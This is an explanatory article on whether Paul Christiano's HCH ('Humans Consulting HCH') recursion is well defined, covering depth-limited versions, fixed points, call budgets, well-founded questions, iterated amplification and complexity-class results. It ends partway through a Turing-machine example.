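# Depth-limited HCH and whether the unlimited HCH tree is well defined

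## What HCH is and why its definition needs care

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imagined procedure for answering questions. A person can consult a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they could also consult the machine. The idea comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), who posted it on 29 January 2016 and reposted it on 25 November 2018. The repost, *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), calls the person Hugh. Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, that copy can consult another, and so on, with no stated end.

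Christiano wanted a precise stand-in for what the post calls "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude with as much help in thinking as they could use. Nobody can build HCH, but it can serve as a target. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method called iterated amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the replies. The model then learns to predict the person's final answer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, says this kind of training would end in HCH if the model became a perfect predictor, which would take unlimited data, model size and training time.

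A target of this kind is of little use unless its definition picks out one thing. Richard Kennaway raised this doubt in a 2018 comment under Christiano's repost, asking, "How does the recursion bottom out?" If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then a perfect imitation of Hugh must also ask the machine, and so must the imitation inside that one. If he answers without the machine, the machine is never used. If the chain somehow ends at the nth Hugh, that Hugh has to answer unaided, and Kennaway asked what makes him different from the Hugh one step above and whether he knows that he is the last.

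Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that it depends on what Hugh does with the question. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, he creates an infinite tower in which nobody does any work, but if he answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller parts, the tree can end. In reply to a third commenter, cousin_it, Christiano conceded that when the chains of queries do not end, even a full description of Hugh does not determine HCH, and there is "a class of solutions".

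### Answer tables and the consultation map

Questions and answers are finite messages. Christiano's earlier post *Implementing our considered judgment* defines them as files on a particular computer, each at most one gigabyte. This limit leaves room for a long book or a large program, and it makes the number of possible questions finite, though far too large to list.

The person is treated as a function from questions to answers, possibly a random one, since the same person may respond differently to the same question. Everything else stays fixed, including the person's knowledge, mood, tools, surroundings and time allowed. Christiano pictures "the same two days unfolding over and over again", with only the question and the machine changing. The time allowance is a free choice. Ought, a research organisation that has run experiments on splitting up questions, gives the person 15 minutes in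 its overview *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Rafael Harth, commenting on the 2018 repost, accordingly treats HCH as a family of schemes with two parameters, the person and the time each copy has to think.

An *answer table*, written J, specifies the machine's reply to every possible question, either as one fixed answer or as a probability distribution over answers. The entries don't have to be true or even sensible, so a table with "yes" in every row still counts as an answer table.

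The *consultation map*, written F, turns one answer table into another. With a table J installed as the machine, the person is asked every possible question, starting afresh each time. Their answers make up a new table, F(J), which Christiano writes as R[J]. If J is random, each consultation is a fresh draw from the relevant row, so asking the same thing twice may bring two different replies. F covers only one layer of consulting, in which the person uses J as it stands, regardless of where its entries came from.

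A multiplication that Ought uses as an illustration is enough to show all of this. Suppose that only three questions exist:

- A: What is 351 × 5019?
- B: What is 300 × 5019?
- C: What is 51 × 5019?

The person works out B and C by hand without consulting anyone. For A, the person asks the machine B and C and adds the two replies, or writes "no result" if either is not a number. Let the starting table J₀ contain "no idea" in every row. Applying F twice then gives the following.

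| Question | J₀ | F(J₀) | F(F(J₀)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no idea | no result | 1,761,669 |
| B | no idea | 1,505,700 | 1,505,700 |
| C | no idea | 255,969 | 255,969 |

After one application, the person answers B and C correctly, because those answers don't depend on the machine. A is still missing, because the machine the person asked had no answer. After the second application, A is correct too, and a third changes nothing.

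The definition also allows for random answers. Suppose the person gets C wrong one time in a hundred and writes 255,959. The row for C then holds a distribution, with 99% on the right number and 1% on the wrong one. As a result, the row for A holds 1,761,669 with probability 0.99 and 1,761,659 with probability 0.01. A more careful person might ask C three times and take the majority answer. Because the three replies are separate draws, the error on A would fall to about 3 in 10,000. That person follows a different procedure and so has a different F.

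### The call tree, and copies that answer once

F covers all questions at once but only one layer of consultation, whereas the *call tree* starts from a single question and includes every layer below it. The tree for A has A at the root and B and C beneath it, with a separate copy of the person answering each of the three questions. The tree for B is a single node. The tree may differ from run to run if the person chooses each subquestion based on the last reply or acts partly at random.

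Consulting uses none of the top person's time. Ought adopts this convention because the top person's 15 minutes would otherwise have to cover the work of the entire tree, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. Harth describes it as freezing time for whoever asked until the answer comes back.

Each copy in the tree sees one message and sends one answer. The copies working on B and C never communicate with each other. The person working on A cannot go back to either of them and ask to see the long multiplication, and can only ask a new copy a new question. This version is now usually called *weak HCH*, and it is the one discussed here. A richer version, *strong HCH*, lets a person send follow-up messages to the same copy, a feature that Ought traces to a separate post by Christiano.

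Weak HCH is simpler to define because its machine has no memory of earlier exchanges. A list of questions and answers describes it completely. A machine that could hold a conversation would need an entry for every possible history of messages. The restriction also settles one of Kennaway's puzzles, which is how the last Hugh in a chain knows that he is the last. He knows only if the message he receives includes that information. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass down a number recording how far a question has been divided, or even the whole stack of questions above it. "What is 51 × 5019?" and "What is 51 × 5019? (You are at level 7.)" then have separate rows in the answer table, and the person may treat them quite differently.

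### Three readings of one definition

Writers on HCH have used the name for three constructions that are easy to run together.

On the *limit reading*, one counts levels. Start from a *base table* J₀, which holds the answers of whoever, or whatever, cannot consult anyone. Apply F to it n times:

J₁ = F(J₀), J₂ = F(J₁), …, Jₙ = F(Jₙ₋₁).

The table Jₙ is *depth-n HCH*, and unqualified HCH is the limit of Jₙ as n grows, if that limit exists. Ought similarly describes a recursion capped at n calls and identifies HCH as the case where n is unbounded, although its n counts calls across the whole tree rather than levels. Harth also writes a limit over n, for a variant that replaces the machine with a prediction algorithm, and adds that it couldn't be carried out literally because it would take infinitely many rounds of training. Iterated amplification has the same structure. The model in Christiano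 and colleagues' scheme starts by answering at random, which amounts to a random base table, and each round of training would apply F once if it were perfect.

The *fixed-point reading* dispenses with levels and treats the definition as an equation to solve:

J = F(J).

A table that satisfies the equation is a *fixed point* of F. If it is used as the machine, the person gives back exactly the answers already in it. *Implementing our considered judgment* makes this the official definition. A table with J = R[J] reflects the person's considered judgment, in the sense that further reflection leaves every answer unchanged. The post notes that at least one such table always exists if answers may be random. Hubinger also defines HCH this way, as "the fixed point" of an operator that serves the same purpose as F. This wording assumes that there is only one fixed point. When cousin_it suggested to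 Christiano that the process probably has many and that some might be strange, Christiano agreed that this can happen. He thought that anyone worried about a bad solution would have to rule it out, since no method could be counted on to find the good one unprompted.

The third reading, the *running reading*, treats HCH as a process. A person receives a question and starts a new copy of themselves for each subquestion, those copies start copies of their own, and the replies travel back up to the top. Hubinger's description of HCH as "a massive tree of humans" suggests this picture, and so does Ought's multiplication. No table of answers exists in advance, and only questions that somebody asks receive answers. HCH's answer to a question is what the person at the root finally says. If the tree never stops growing, the root may wait forever, in which case there is no answer.

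Christiano's wording suggests more than one definition. The 2018 repost opens with the equation (the machine does what Hugh would do with the machine), then immediately expands it into a copy consulting a copy consulting a copy. The version on the explanatory site Arbital, *Humans consulting HCH*, never quite states the equation. It starts with a machine that imitates a person, then supposes that the imitated person has a question-answering machine too, and ends with an ellipsis, which is closer to adding levels one at a time. The difference doesn't matter for many purposes.

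It is harmless in the multiplication example. If we ignore the random slips, the limit reading reaches the table in the last column above after two steps. That table is also the only fixed point, because the person's answers to B and C do not depend on the machine, and those answers determine the answer to A. Running the tree for A involves three people and returns 1,761,669.

Now change one habit. When asked C, the person no longer multiplies but hands C to the machine unchanged and copies out the reply, as in Vaniver's infinite tower. The three readings come apart:

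- **Limit:** starting from "no idea" in every row, C stays at "no idea" at every depth and A stays at "no result". Starting from a base table with 7 in the row for C, C stays at 7, and A settles at 1,505,707. A limit exists in both cases, but the base table has decided what it is.
- **Fixed point:** any answer to C solves the equation, and so does any probability distribution over answers. Each choice fixes its own answer to A, so F has infinitely many fixed points, one of which happens to contain the correct product.
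- **Running:** the tree for C is an endless chain of people passing along the same message. The person working on A gets a prompt reply to B, never gets one to C, and never answers.

B has the same definite answer on all three readings. Only C and the questions that rely on it are a problem. It would be misleading to call HCH as a whole either well defined or ill defined for this person, because the same person can have a definite HCH answer to one question and none, or too many, to another. Whether the readings agree depends on which questions a person asks in response to which others, and on what the person does with the replies. The conditions for agreement are easiest to find by starting with trees that must end because their number of levels is fixed in advance.

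## HCH with a fixed number of levels

Limiting the number of levels turns the circular definition of HCH into an ordinary recursive one. Write HCHₙ for depth-n HCH, the table that appeared above as Jₙ. Then

HCH₀ = J₀ and HCHₙ₊₁ = F(HCHₙ).

HCH₀ is the base table, and each later table depends only on the one before it, so no table appears in its own definition.

### Why every depth has a definite answer table

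Suppose HCHₙ is a complete table, and take any question Q. The person reads Q and either answers it or puts a question q₁ to the machine. The machine draws a reply a₁ from its row for q₁, which exists because the table covers every question. The person reads a₁, then asks something else or stops, and eventually writes a final answer A. The transcript is (Q, q₁, a₁, …, qₖ, aₖ, A), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the person's choices and the machine's replies. The entry for A in the row for Q of HCHₙ₊₁ is the sum of the probabilities of all transcripts that start with Q and end with A. The same calculation fills every other row, so HCHₙ₊₁ is complete too.

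The entries in a row add up to one only if the person is certain to stop after finitely many questions, because any probability of asking forever is not assigned to an entry. The time allowance prevents endless questioning, since writing a question and reading the reply take time even when the reply arrives at once. Christiano and colleagues rule it out in their training scheme by fixing the number of subquestions, k, in advance.

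Limiting the number of levels doesn't by itself guarantee a defined answer. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study language models that call fresh copies of themselves to solve subtasks in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. In their setup, the answer is undefined if any call never returns. This can happen even without recursion, when a single copy never stops generating text.

The argument doesn't require subquestions to be easier than the questions they come from. If the person passes 51 × 5019 to the machine unchanged, they still get a definite answer at every depth, copied from the base table, so a table can be well defined even if it is useless.

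### Choosing the base table

The most natural base table holds the unaided person's answers. Ought's *Recursive amplification*, a page in a programming tutorial, uses this approach. At depth 0 the answerer just answers the question, at depth 1 there is one layer of subquestions, and at depth 2 those subquestions can have subquestions of their own.

Another option is to put a fixed notice, such as "no help available", in every row. A person whose machine returns only the notice has to work alone, so applying F to the table of notices produces roughly the unaided person's answers. Depth n + 1 with the notice therefore roughly matches depth n with the unaided person. The match is exact only if having a useless machine is no worse than having none. Someone who spends 12 of their 15 minutes writing subquestions before giving up will do worse than someone who knew from the start that no help was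 coming.

The base table can also come from a model, such as the random one that iterated amplification starts with. Christiano and colleagues treat a person consulting this random model as essentially equivalent to the person alone. This assumes that the person recognises and ignores nonsense. The person in the multiplication example wouldn't, because they add any two replies that are numbers. If a random model replied "40" to B and "2" to C, they would report 351 × 5019 as 42 at depth 1. At depth 2 they would receive the correct replies to B and C and report the correct product. For other questions, the base table may still affect the answer at much greater depths, or at every depth.

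### Whether the last person knows their place

In a comment under paulfchristiano's repost, Kennaway asked, "Does Hugh^n know he's Hugh^n?" With the formula above, Hugh isn't told n, which is the number of times F is applied. The same Hugh, starting in the same state, fills in every table from HCH₁ to HCHₙ, so two copies at different levels who receive the same question behave the same way until the machine's replies differ. Ought's tutorial code also leaves the depth out of the answerer's prompt, though the program tracks it and fetches subquestions only while it is above zero.

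Kennaway also wondered how the last Hugh could act differently from the one above him. He can because his answers come from the base table, and whoever sets up the procedure chooses that table separately from F. If the base table holds the unaided person's answers, the last Hugh will notice that he has no machine. The Hugh just above him has a working machine and no direct way of knowing that the copies he consults have nobody to ask.

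The designer could instead tell each person how many levels remain, so that nobody at the bottom wastes time on subquestions. Ought includes a similar counter in a simpler scheme, in which several workers handle the same task one after another. Each worker receives the task, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer. With three calls, the formula is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

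The innermost worker goes first and knows that two calls remain. The outermost worker sees that zero calls remain and knows to write the final answer.

Adding a counter to HCH changes the mathematics. A person who knows that three levels remain may respond differently from one who knows that two remain, so each number k needs its own consultation map Fₖ. The depth-n result becomes

Fₙ(Fₙ₋₁(… F₁(J₀) …)).

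The earlier argument still shows that this table exists, but the table no longer comes from applying one map repeatedly. Even if the answers converge as n grows, the limiting table need not be a fixed point of any of the maps.

Writing the counter into the question, as Vaniver suggested, brings back a single F, because the same question with a different number is a different question. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a forum post about which problems HCH could solve in principle, uses this method. The person in its proof has to report the state of a long computation after i steps. They ask for the state after i − 1 steps and for the symbols on either side of the current position in memory, then work out one more step. When i is 0, they return the starting state. The same instructions work for every value of i. A 30-digit counter can start a chain nearly 10³⁰ levels deep without any long messages.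 However, the countdown depends entirely on the person remembering to subtract one, and if they forget, the chain may never end.

### Limiting calls instead of levels

The limit on total calls that Ought uses leaves the number of levels open. The formula is

f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n),

meaning that person H works on task x and can call further copies of H, subject to one limit of n for the whole tree. The reason for studying finite limits is practical. Ought would like a guarantee that some finite amount of computation is enough to reach any achievable quality of answer, and no such guarantee makes sense until the procedure is defined for finite n.

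Each person receives a budget of calls, which enforces the limit. When they ask a subquestion, they specify the maximum number of calls it may use. The reply includes the number actually used, and only that number is subtracted from the asker's budget. Ought attributes this rule to Christiano's code for ALBA, an earlier amplification scheme. In Christiano's version, an agent with no budget left must reply immediately, although the reply can be a request for more.

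Suppose that the person answering 351 × 5019 has a budget of 12 calls, including their own.

| Step | Most it may use | Calls used | Calls left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top person starts work | – | 1 | 11 |
| They ask for 300 × 5019, and a copy multiplies by hand | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| They ask for 51 × 5019, and a copy asks for 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| They ask for 51 × 5019 again, as a check | 6 | 3 | 4 |

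The top person answers 1,761,669 after using 8 of the 12 calls. If the top person didn't get unused calls back, the first two subquestions would have taken 10 of the 11 remaining calls, leaving only one, too few for the three-person check. Asking the subquestions one at a time also matters, because a top person who sent them all at once would have to divide the 11 calls in advance.

The budget also limits how many calls are wasted on a subquestion that makes no progress. Suppose every copy who receives 51 × 5019 passes it on unchanged. The six calls go to a chain of six people, and the last has to reply without help. The top person has wasted six calls but still has four left, along with a correct answer to 300 × 5019.

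This version is well defined for much the same reason as depth-n HCH. With a budget of one call, the person works alone. With a larger budget, they consult only copies with smaller budgets, so we can fill in a table of answers for budgets of one call, then two, then three. The table needs a separate row for each combination of question and budget. Each row must give the number of calls used as well as the reply, because the asker's next move may depend on both.

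A limit on levels fixes the height of the tree but not its width, whereas a limit on calls allows many shapes. Yang and colleagues set separate bounds on the depth of calls, the total text generated and the amount of text a single copy can see at once. They show that extra text can't always make up for missing depth. With a fixed depth limit, their models can solve only what a single copy could solve by regularly summarising its own notes, even if total text is unlimited. Without a depth limit, the same models can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time exponential in the amount of text one copy can see. Complexity theorists widely believe, but haven't proved, that this is a larger class of problems.

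### Ten levels, ten questions and one day each

In the comments under paulfchristiano's repost, cousin_it asked about a specific case. Each person has one day to think and can ask ten questions of the next level, and there are ten levels in total. The number of people in the full tree is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111.

At one day each, that comes to about 3 million person-years. A billion of the people, 90% of the total, are on the bottom level and have nobody to consult. The ten levels include the top person, so this is depth-9 HCH with the unaided person as the base table. Ten levels below the top person would take ten times as many person-years.

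The same number of calls would be enough for a tree of 30 levels in which each person asks two questions, or for a single chain of more than a billion people. The time needed also depends on the order of work. The ten-level tree could finish in ten days if everybody sends out their ten questions together, but it takes 3 million years if everybody waits for one reply before asking the next question, because only one person works at a time.

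Some of this effort would be repeated. Vaniver pointed out in the same thread that copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Ought suggests saving each response and reusing it when the same input comes up again. This doesn't change the result if the person always gives the same answer to the same input and the saved answer came from a copy with the same number of levels below it. If the person makes random slips, reusing answers does change the procedure. For example, someone who asks for 51 × 5019 three times and takes the majority answer would get the same saved reply each time, so asking repeatedly would no longer catch mistakes.

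Christiano guessed that the ten-level tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity". He said that this depended on the person and was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic. He also assumed that people in the tree could use pointers, which are references to data that someone can open or pass on without reading. Pointers let a group work with far more material than would fit in any one message.

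cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels. Christiano didn't reply in the thread. The objection is a serious one, because the 3 million person-years include no period of study longer than a day. Whatever one copy learns has to reach the others as a message that they can understand in part of a day. Splitting up the work helps if the ideas of general relativity can be divided into pieces that small, and the size of the tree is no evidence that they can.

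### Whether each round of training adds a level

Iterated amplification avoids running the full tree, because each round of training needs only one layer of consultation. Participants in online discussions of the method disagreed about how generally it holds that n rounds of training produce depth-n HCH.

One participant thought that a sufficiently capable learner would match a tree one level deeper after each round. Another objected that this isn't true of amplification in general, because "amplification" covers any method of making the current model more capable. If the method allows only one question to one copy, it approximates a chain of people with no branches. If it gives the model more facts and uses no copies, it doesn't resemble HCH at all. The objector added that the standard question-splitting version is meant to approximate HCH, and agreed that the first participant's view sounded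 right for a model trained that way.

For the standard version, the proof takes one step. Let Xₙ be the model after n rounds, with X₀ as the base table. If Xₙ gives the same answers as HCHₙ, a person consulting it gives the answers in F(HCHₙ), which is HCHₙ₊₁. A model that imitates those answers perfectly therefore matches HCHₙ₊₁. Perfect imitation requires the model to be right about every subquestion that might come up, and Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions must cover these subquestions as well as the questions of real interest. If the person's answers vary at random, the model must reproduce their whole distribution, because a model that always gave the most common answer would be a different table.

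Each round also has to finish before the next begins. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, however, four processes ran in parallel. One collected decisions from the expert, which was a hand-written program in place of a human. Another trained a second model to predict those decisions, a third used that predictor to generate answers, and the fourth trained the main model on the answers. No single number of levels describes the main model, because it changed throughout. At a given moment, a model trained this way might answer one kind of question that needs five levels but fail at another kind that needs only three.

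*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* connects rounds with levels by sorting the tasks into sets T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. In round n, the model solves tasks in Tₙ by splitting them into tasks from Tₙ₋₁, which it can already solve directly. It then learns to solve the tasks in Tₙ directly. By design, each round adds a level for the tasks in its own set, but it may not add one for tasks outside the sets.

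Xₙ and HCHₙ agree if they give the same answers, even if they reach them differently. Christiano and colleagues stress that the trained model has no recursive structure and may solve a problem completely differently from the person who split it up. This is also why training could save so much work. Ten perfect rounds of training, starting from a random model, correspond to the ten-level tree. A single call to the resulting model would then replace more than a billion days of work.

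Harth's comment under paulfchristiano's repost drops the assumption of perfect imitation. It starts with HCHᴾ₀, a prediction algorithm P's learned prediction of the person's output, and defines each later HCHᴾₙ as P's learned prediction of the output of HCHᴾₙ₋₁. Taken literally, this removes the person after the first step and leaves P imitating itself. The repost defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ, which suggests the following correction:

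HCHᴾₙ₊₁ = P's learned prediction of F(HCHᴾₙ).

If P makes mistakes, these tables can drift away from HCHₙ, and any limit they reach will depend on P as well as on the person. Each step requires its own training process, so, as Harth noted, nobody could reach the limit. But finitely many perfect steps are enough for a question whose answer stops changing at some finite depth.

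## Questions that reduce to smaller questions, and what extra depth then adds

For some questions, adding levels eventually stops changing the answer. In the multiplication example, the answer to 351 × 5019 is the same at depth 2 and at every greater depth, because the person can work out both subquestions by hand. The same is true of any question where every chain of subquestions ends at something a person can answer without help. For these questions, the three readings of HCH give the same answer.

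### When the three readings agree

One question *can lead to* another if a person working on the first might put the second to the machine, given some possible replies to whatever they asked before it. A question is *well-founded* if it doesn't start an endless chain of questions in which each can lead to the next. Suppose a person working on 351 × 5019 asks the machine only for 51 × 5019. If a person given 51 × 5019 multiplies by hand, both questions are well-founded. If they pass it to the machine unchanged, 51 × 5019 leads to itself, so neither question is well-founded.

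The *height* of a well-founded question is the number of steps in the longest chain that starts from it. A question that the person always answers without consulting the machine has height 0. In the original example, 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019 have height 0 and 351 × 5019 has height 1.

If Q is a well-founded question of height h, then depth-n HCH gives the same answer to Q for every n greater than h, whatever the base table. Every fixed point of the consultation map F also gives this answer, and so does running the tree. If the person acts partly at random, "the same answer" means the same probability distribution over answers.

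The proof is by induction on height, starting at 0. On a height-0 question, the person never consults the machine and so gives the same answer whichever table J is installed. The row for that question in F(J) is therefore the same for every J. Every table from depth 1 onwards is F applied to some table, and so is any fixed point, because it equals F applied to itself. All of these tables therefore agree on every height-0 question.

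Suppose the result holds for all heights below h, and let Q be a question of height h. Every question the person might ask while working on Q has height at most h − 1. At depth n, the person consults the depth-(n − 1) table. If n is greater than h, then n − 1 is greater than h − 1, so the row for the first subquestion has already settled, and the first reply has the same distribution at every such depth. The person's next question depends only on the person and that reply, and its row has settled too. The same argument applies to each later question, so every possible transcript, and therefore every final answer, has the same probability at every depth above h.

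The same argument applies to a person consulting a fixed point, because the fixed point gives the settled answer distributions for the smaller questions. In the running tree, copies of the person answer these questions, which have smaller height. By the same induction, those copies finish and their replies have the settled distribution.

A settled answer can still be wrong. *Implementing our considered judgment* gives the example of a 4-year-old, who would play terrible chess even with access to their own considered judgment. The child's answers may settle on bad moves. In the same post, Christiano hopes that careful checking can catch harmful answers, and suggests concentrating on well-founded sets of questions if it can't.

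### Why the condition covers every possible reply

People often choose their next question after reading the last reply, so the shape of the tree depends on the answers. Suppose a person asked for 351 × 5019 first asks for 300 × 5019. If the reply is "no idea", they write "no result" and stop. If the reply is a number, they ask for 351 × 5019 again, hoping to check their work. The real reply is a number, so each copy asks the original question again and the tree never ends. Someone who looked only at a table with "no idea" in every row would miss this problem, because with that table the person stops after one question.

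It would be enough for the chains to end within some fixed number of levels when copies give their actual replies. But checking this weaker condition requires knowing those replies, which the definition of HCH is supposed to supply. The stronger condition depends only on the person's habits.

Random slips are another reason for caution. Suppose the person gets 51 × 5019 wrong one time in a hundred, catches every wrong reply by checking the digits, and then asks for 351 × 5019 again. The chance of k restarts in a row is 1 in 100ᵏ. Nearly every tree ends after a few people, but 351 × 5019 isn't well-founded, because an endless run of slips is possible. The depth-n answers approach a limit but don't reach it exactly at any depth.

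### Why each question must have finitely many possible subquestions

If there were infinitely many possible messages, a well-founded question might not have a height. For example, the person could ask the machine to name any positive whole number, receive N, and then ask a question that starts a countdown from N. Every countdown reaches zero, so no chain is endless, but the chains can be arbitrarily long, so no fixed number of levels is enough for all of them.

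If the copy names N with probability 1 in 2ᴺ, the chance that the countdown is too long for the available levels halves with each added level. The depth-n answer then approaches a limit but doesn't settle at any finite depth. Every fixed point still gives the same answer. That part of the proof relies only on the fact that every chain of questions ends, so it doesn't need numbered heights.

If each question can lead to only finitely many others, every well-founded question has a height. This follows from König's lemma, which states that an infinite tree contains an endless path if each of its points has only finitely many branches. The path starts at the root and always moves to a branch that contains infinitely many points. Such a branch always exists, because finitely many finite branches can't make up an infinite tree. The tree of all chains that start from a well-founded question must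 therefore be finite, since otherwise it would contain an endless chain. A finite tree has a longest chain, so the question has a height.

Christiano's limit of one gigabyte per message is more than enough, since it leaves only finitely many possible questions. It also limits the height of the tree below a well-founded question. A chain from such a question can't return to an earlier question, because it could then repeat the loop forever, so it includes each possible question at most once.

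### Chess with a move counter

*Implementing our considered judgment* uses chess to show how far this kind of recursion can go. Suppose a person is asked whether White wins from some position. For each of White's moves, the person asks the machine whether White wins from the position that follows. If any reply is yes, White wins. If the position is already checkmate, the person reports the result. Christiano concludes by induction that the person's considered judgment about such questions can be perfect, but adds that drawn games need care to keep the recursion well-founded. This is because chess positions can repeat.

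Adding a counter solves this. The question becomes "Can White force checkmate within k moves?", counting moves by either side. The person follows these rules:

- If Black is already in checkmate, answer yes.
- Otherwise, if k is 0 or the game has ended, answer no.
- If it's White's turn, ask the same question with k − 1 for each position that White can move to, and answer yes if at least one reply is yes.
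- If it's Black's turn, do the same for each of Black's moves, and answer yes only if every reply is yes.

The counter falls by one at every level, so the height is at most k. A "White to play and mate in two" chess problem has three moves (White's, Black's and White's again), so its height is at most 3 and its answer settles by depth 4. The answer is also correct if the person follows the rules, because each reply depends only on correct replies with smaller counters.

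If we ignore the rules that declare a draw after repeated positions or a long stretch without progress, a large enough counter settles whether White can force a win. If White's quickest forced win takes k moves against the best defence, the position after the first move is k − 1 moves from the win, the next is k − 2, and so on down to 0. These positions are all different, so k must be smaller than the number of possible positions. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece. Allowing for whose turn it is and for special moves such as castling, there are fewer than 10⁷⁵ positions. So a counter starting at 10⁷⁵ is enough, and it fits on one line. The full tree is far too large to run, but every question in it has a definite answer.

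### Splitting a conjecture into lemmas

Most problems have no obvious counter. In the comments under paulfchristiano's repost, Vaniver described how Hugh might try to prove a mathematical conjecture. Hugh doesn't know how to prove it, but he could if he had three lemmas, A, B and C, so he asks the machine for each. The copy of Hugh working on A doesn't know how to prove it either, so it asks for three smaller lemmas, Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy that receives Aa proves it and sends back the proof. Once the copy working on A has a proof, a disproof or a verdict of "indeterminate" for each smaller lemma, it can write a conclusion about A or ask about something else.

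Vaniver thought that this process "looks like it will terminate", but nothing in the description guarantees it. A lemma can be harder than the theorem it is meant to help prove, and a copy might attack it by going back to the original conjecture. Vaniver suggested passing down the stack of questions partly to deal with loops in which A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. A copy that sees its planned question in the stack can refuse to ask it. This catches exact repetitions, but not the same lemma in different words or an endless series of new lemmas.

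A counter would guarantee an end here as well. Each copy could be asked to settle a lemma using at most k further levels. When k reaches 0, the copy would return "I didn't know how to make progress", a reply that Vaniver also suggested. Every such request is well-founded, but whether a lemma can be settled within k levels is a different question from whether it is true, and the answer can change as k grows. A conjecture that is indeterminate with 10 levels might have a proof that needs 11. The number of positions in chess sets a limit beyond which a larger counter makes no difference, but the person usually has no such limit for a mathematical question.

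### What is gained if the questions must shrink

Kennaway accepted in the same thread that Hugh could end the recursion by asking only questions that were smaller "in some well-ordered sense" and doing the rest of the work himself. But this seemed to him to have no benefit unless the machine could simulate Hugh faster than Hugh could think, and even a faster machine would only give "the same answer that unaided Hugh would have got". Nobody in the thread answered this objection.

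Splitting a question among many people gets around the limit on each person's time. If there are always 30 legal moves in the mate-in-two problem, Ought's allowance of 15 minutes gives each person in the tree 30 seconds per move to write a question and read the reply. Together they examine 27,000 final positions. One person spending 30 seconds on each position would need 225 hours. In 15 minutes alone, Hugh could examine only 30 of them, so he would have to guess or rely on his intuition for chess. The machine doesn't need to be faster than Hugh, because consulting it takes none of his time beyond writing questions and reading replies.

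Kennaway has a stronger case if "unaided Hugh" means a Hugh with unlimited time. That Hugh could work through the same tree alone, one question at a time, keeping notes and starting each question afresh. For a well-founded question, he would finish and reach the same answer, or the same distribution of answers if he sometimes makes mistakes. HCH adds no further source of insight, but it defines precisely what Hugh would conclude after far more work than he could do in his lifetime, provided he can divide the work into short stretches.

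Each extra level can add a lot of work before the answer stops changing. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a search in which the person splits the candidates into two groups, asks the machine for the best in each, and compares the two winners. Each additional level doubles the number of candidates the search can cover. Twenty levels below the top can cover just over a million candidates, and forty can cover about a trillion. No individual has to do more than compare two proposals, although the result is only as good as those comparisons.

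### Measuring the tree's power with complexity classes

Complexity theory offers a way to ask what such a tree could do in principle. The idea is to replace the person with a *polynomial-time* algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Three classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
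- PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2 raised to a polynomial number of steps.

Every problem in P is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is in EXP.

Evan Hubinger applied this approach to HCH and several related proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumed that the human can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing harder, and that the trained model can be arbitrarily powerful. The polynomial limit applies only to the human's own work. Consulting the model takes one step, plus the time to write the question and read the reply.

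In Hubinger's definition, a training proposal *accesses* a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, there is a strategy the human could follow such that every model that is optimal under that strategy answers the problem correctly. The human can choose a different strategy for each problem. They don't need to be able to verify the answer, as long as they would have reason to trust it if they knew the model was optimal.

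Hubinger's test requires every optimal model to answer correctly. When a model is trained to imitate a human consulting it, an optimal model gives exactly the answers the human would give when consulting that same model, so it is a fixed point of F. If two fixed points gave different answers to a yes-or-no problem, one of them would be wrong and the strategy would fail the test, so it isn't enough to show that a good fixed point exists. Hubinger's proof replaces calls to the model with calls to the human, which is valid only because his questions are well-founded. The agreement theorem then ensures that every optimal model gives the same answer.

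### Simulating a computer one step at a time

Hubinger's proofs use a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine, by a fixed rule, what the head writes, whether it moves left, right or nowhere, and which state comes next. The machine stops when it reaches a state marked "accept" or "reject".

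In his first strategy for weak HCH, each question gives the machine's state, the head's position and everything on the tape. The person works out one step. If the machine has stopped, they report the result, and otherwise they ask about the new configuration and copy out the reply. *Implementing our considered judgment* had already suggested the same method for any computation that fits in a gigabyte. Each person asks at most one question, so the tree is a single chain, which ends because the machine halts. This strategy only reaches PSPACE, because the contents of the tape have to fit into a message of polynomial length.

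In the same post, Hubinger gave a better strategy for a different proposal, *market making*, in which one model predicts what a human will conclude and another tries to change that prediction. The human asks about one cell at a time instead of sending the whole tape. A commenter sketched a similar proof for weak HCH, using questions such as "Does cell x have value y at time t?" In a computation with 2ⁿ steps, times and positions can be written in about n binary digits, so the questions stay short even when the tape is exponentially long. Hubinger replied that he was already working on a version of his proof for amplification, and in July 2020 he published a follow-up that raised the result for weak HCH from PSPACE to EXP.

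The improved strategy is the step-by-step countdown described earlier, and it uses two kinds of question about a problem p. The question "p:i" asks for the machine's state and the symbol under its head after i steps. The question "p:i:j" asks for the symbol j cells to the right of the head after i steps, with negative numbers for cells to the left. The following machine, which starts on a blank tape and stops after three steps, shows how they fit together:

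- In state a, reading a blank: write 1, move right and switch to state b.
- In state b, reading a blank: write 1, move left and switch to state c.
- In state c: accept if the symbol is 1, and reject if it is blank.

| Question | Subquestions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
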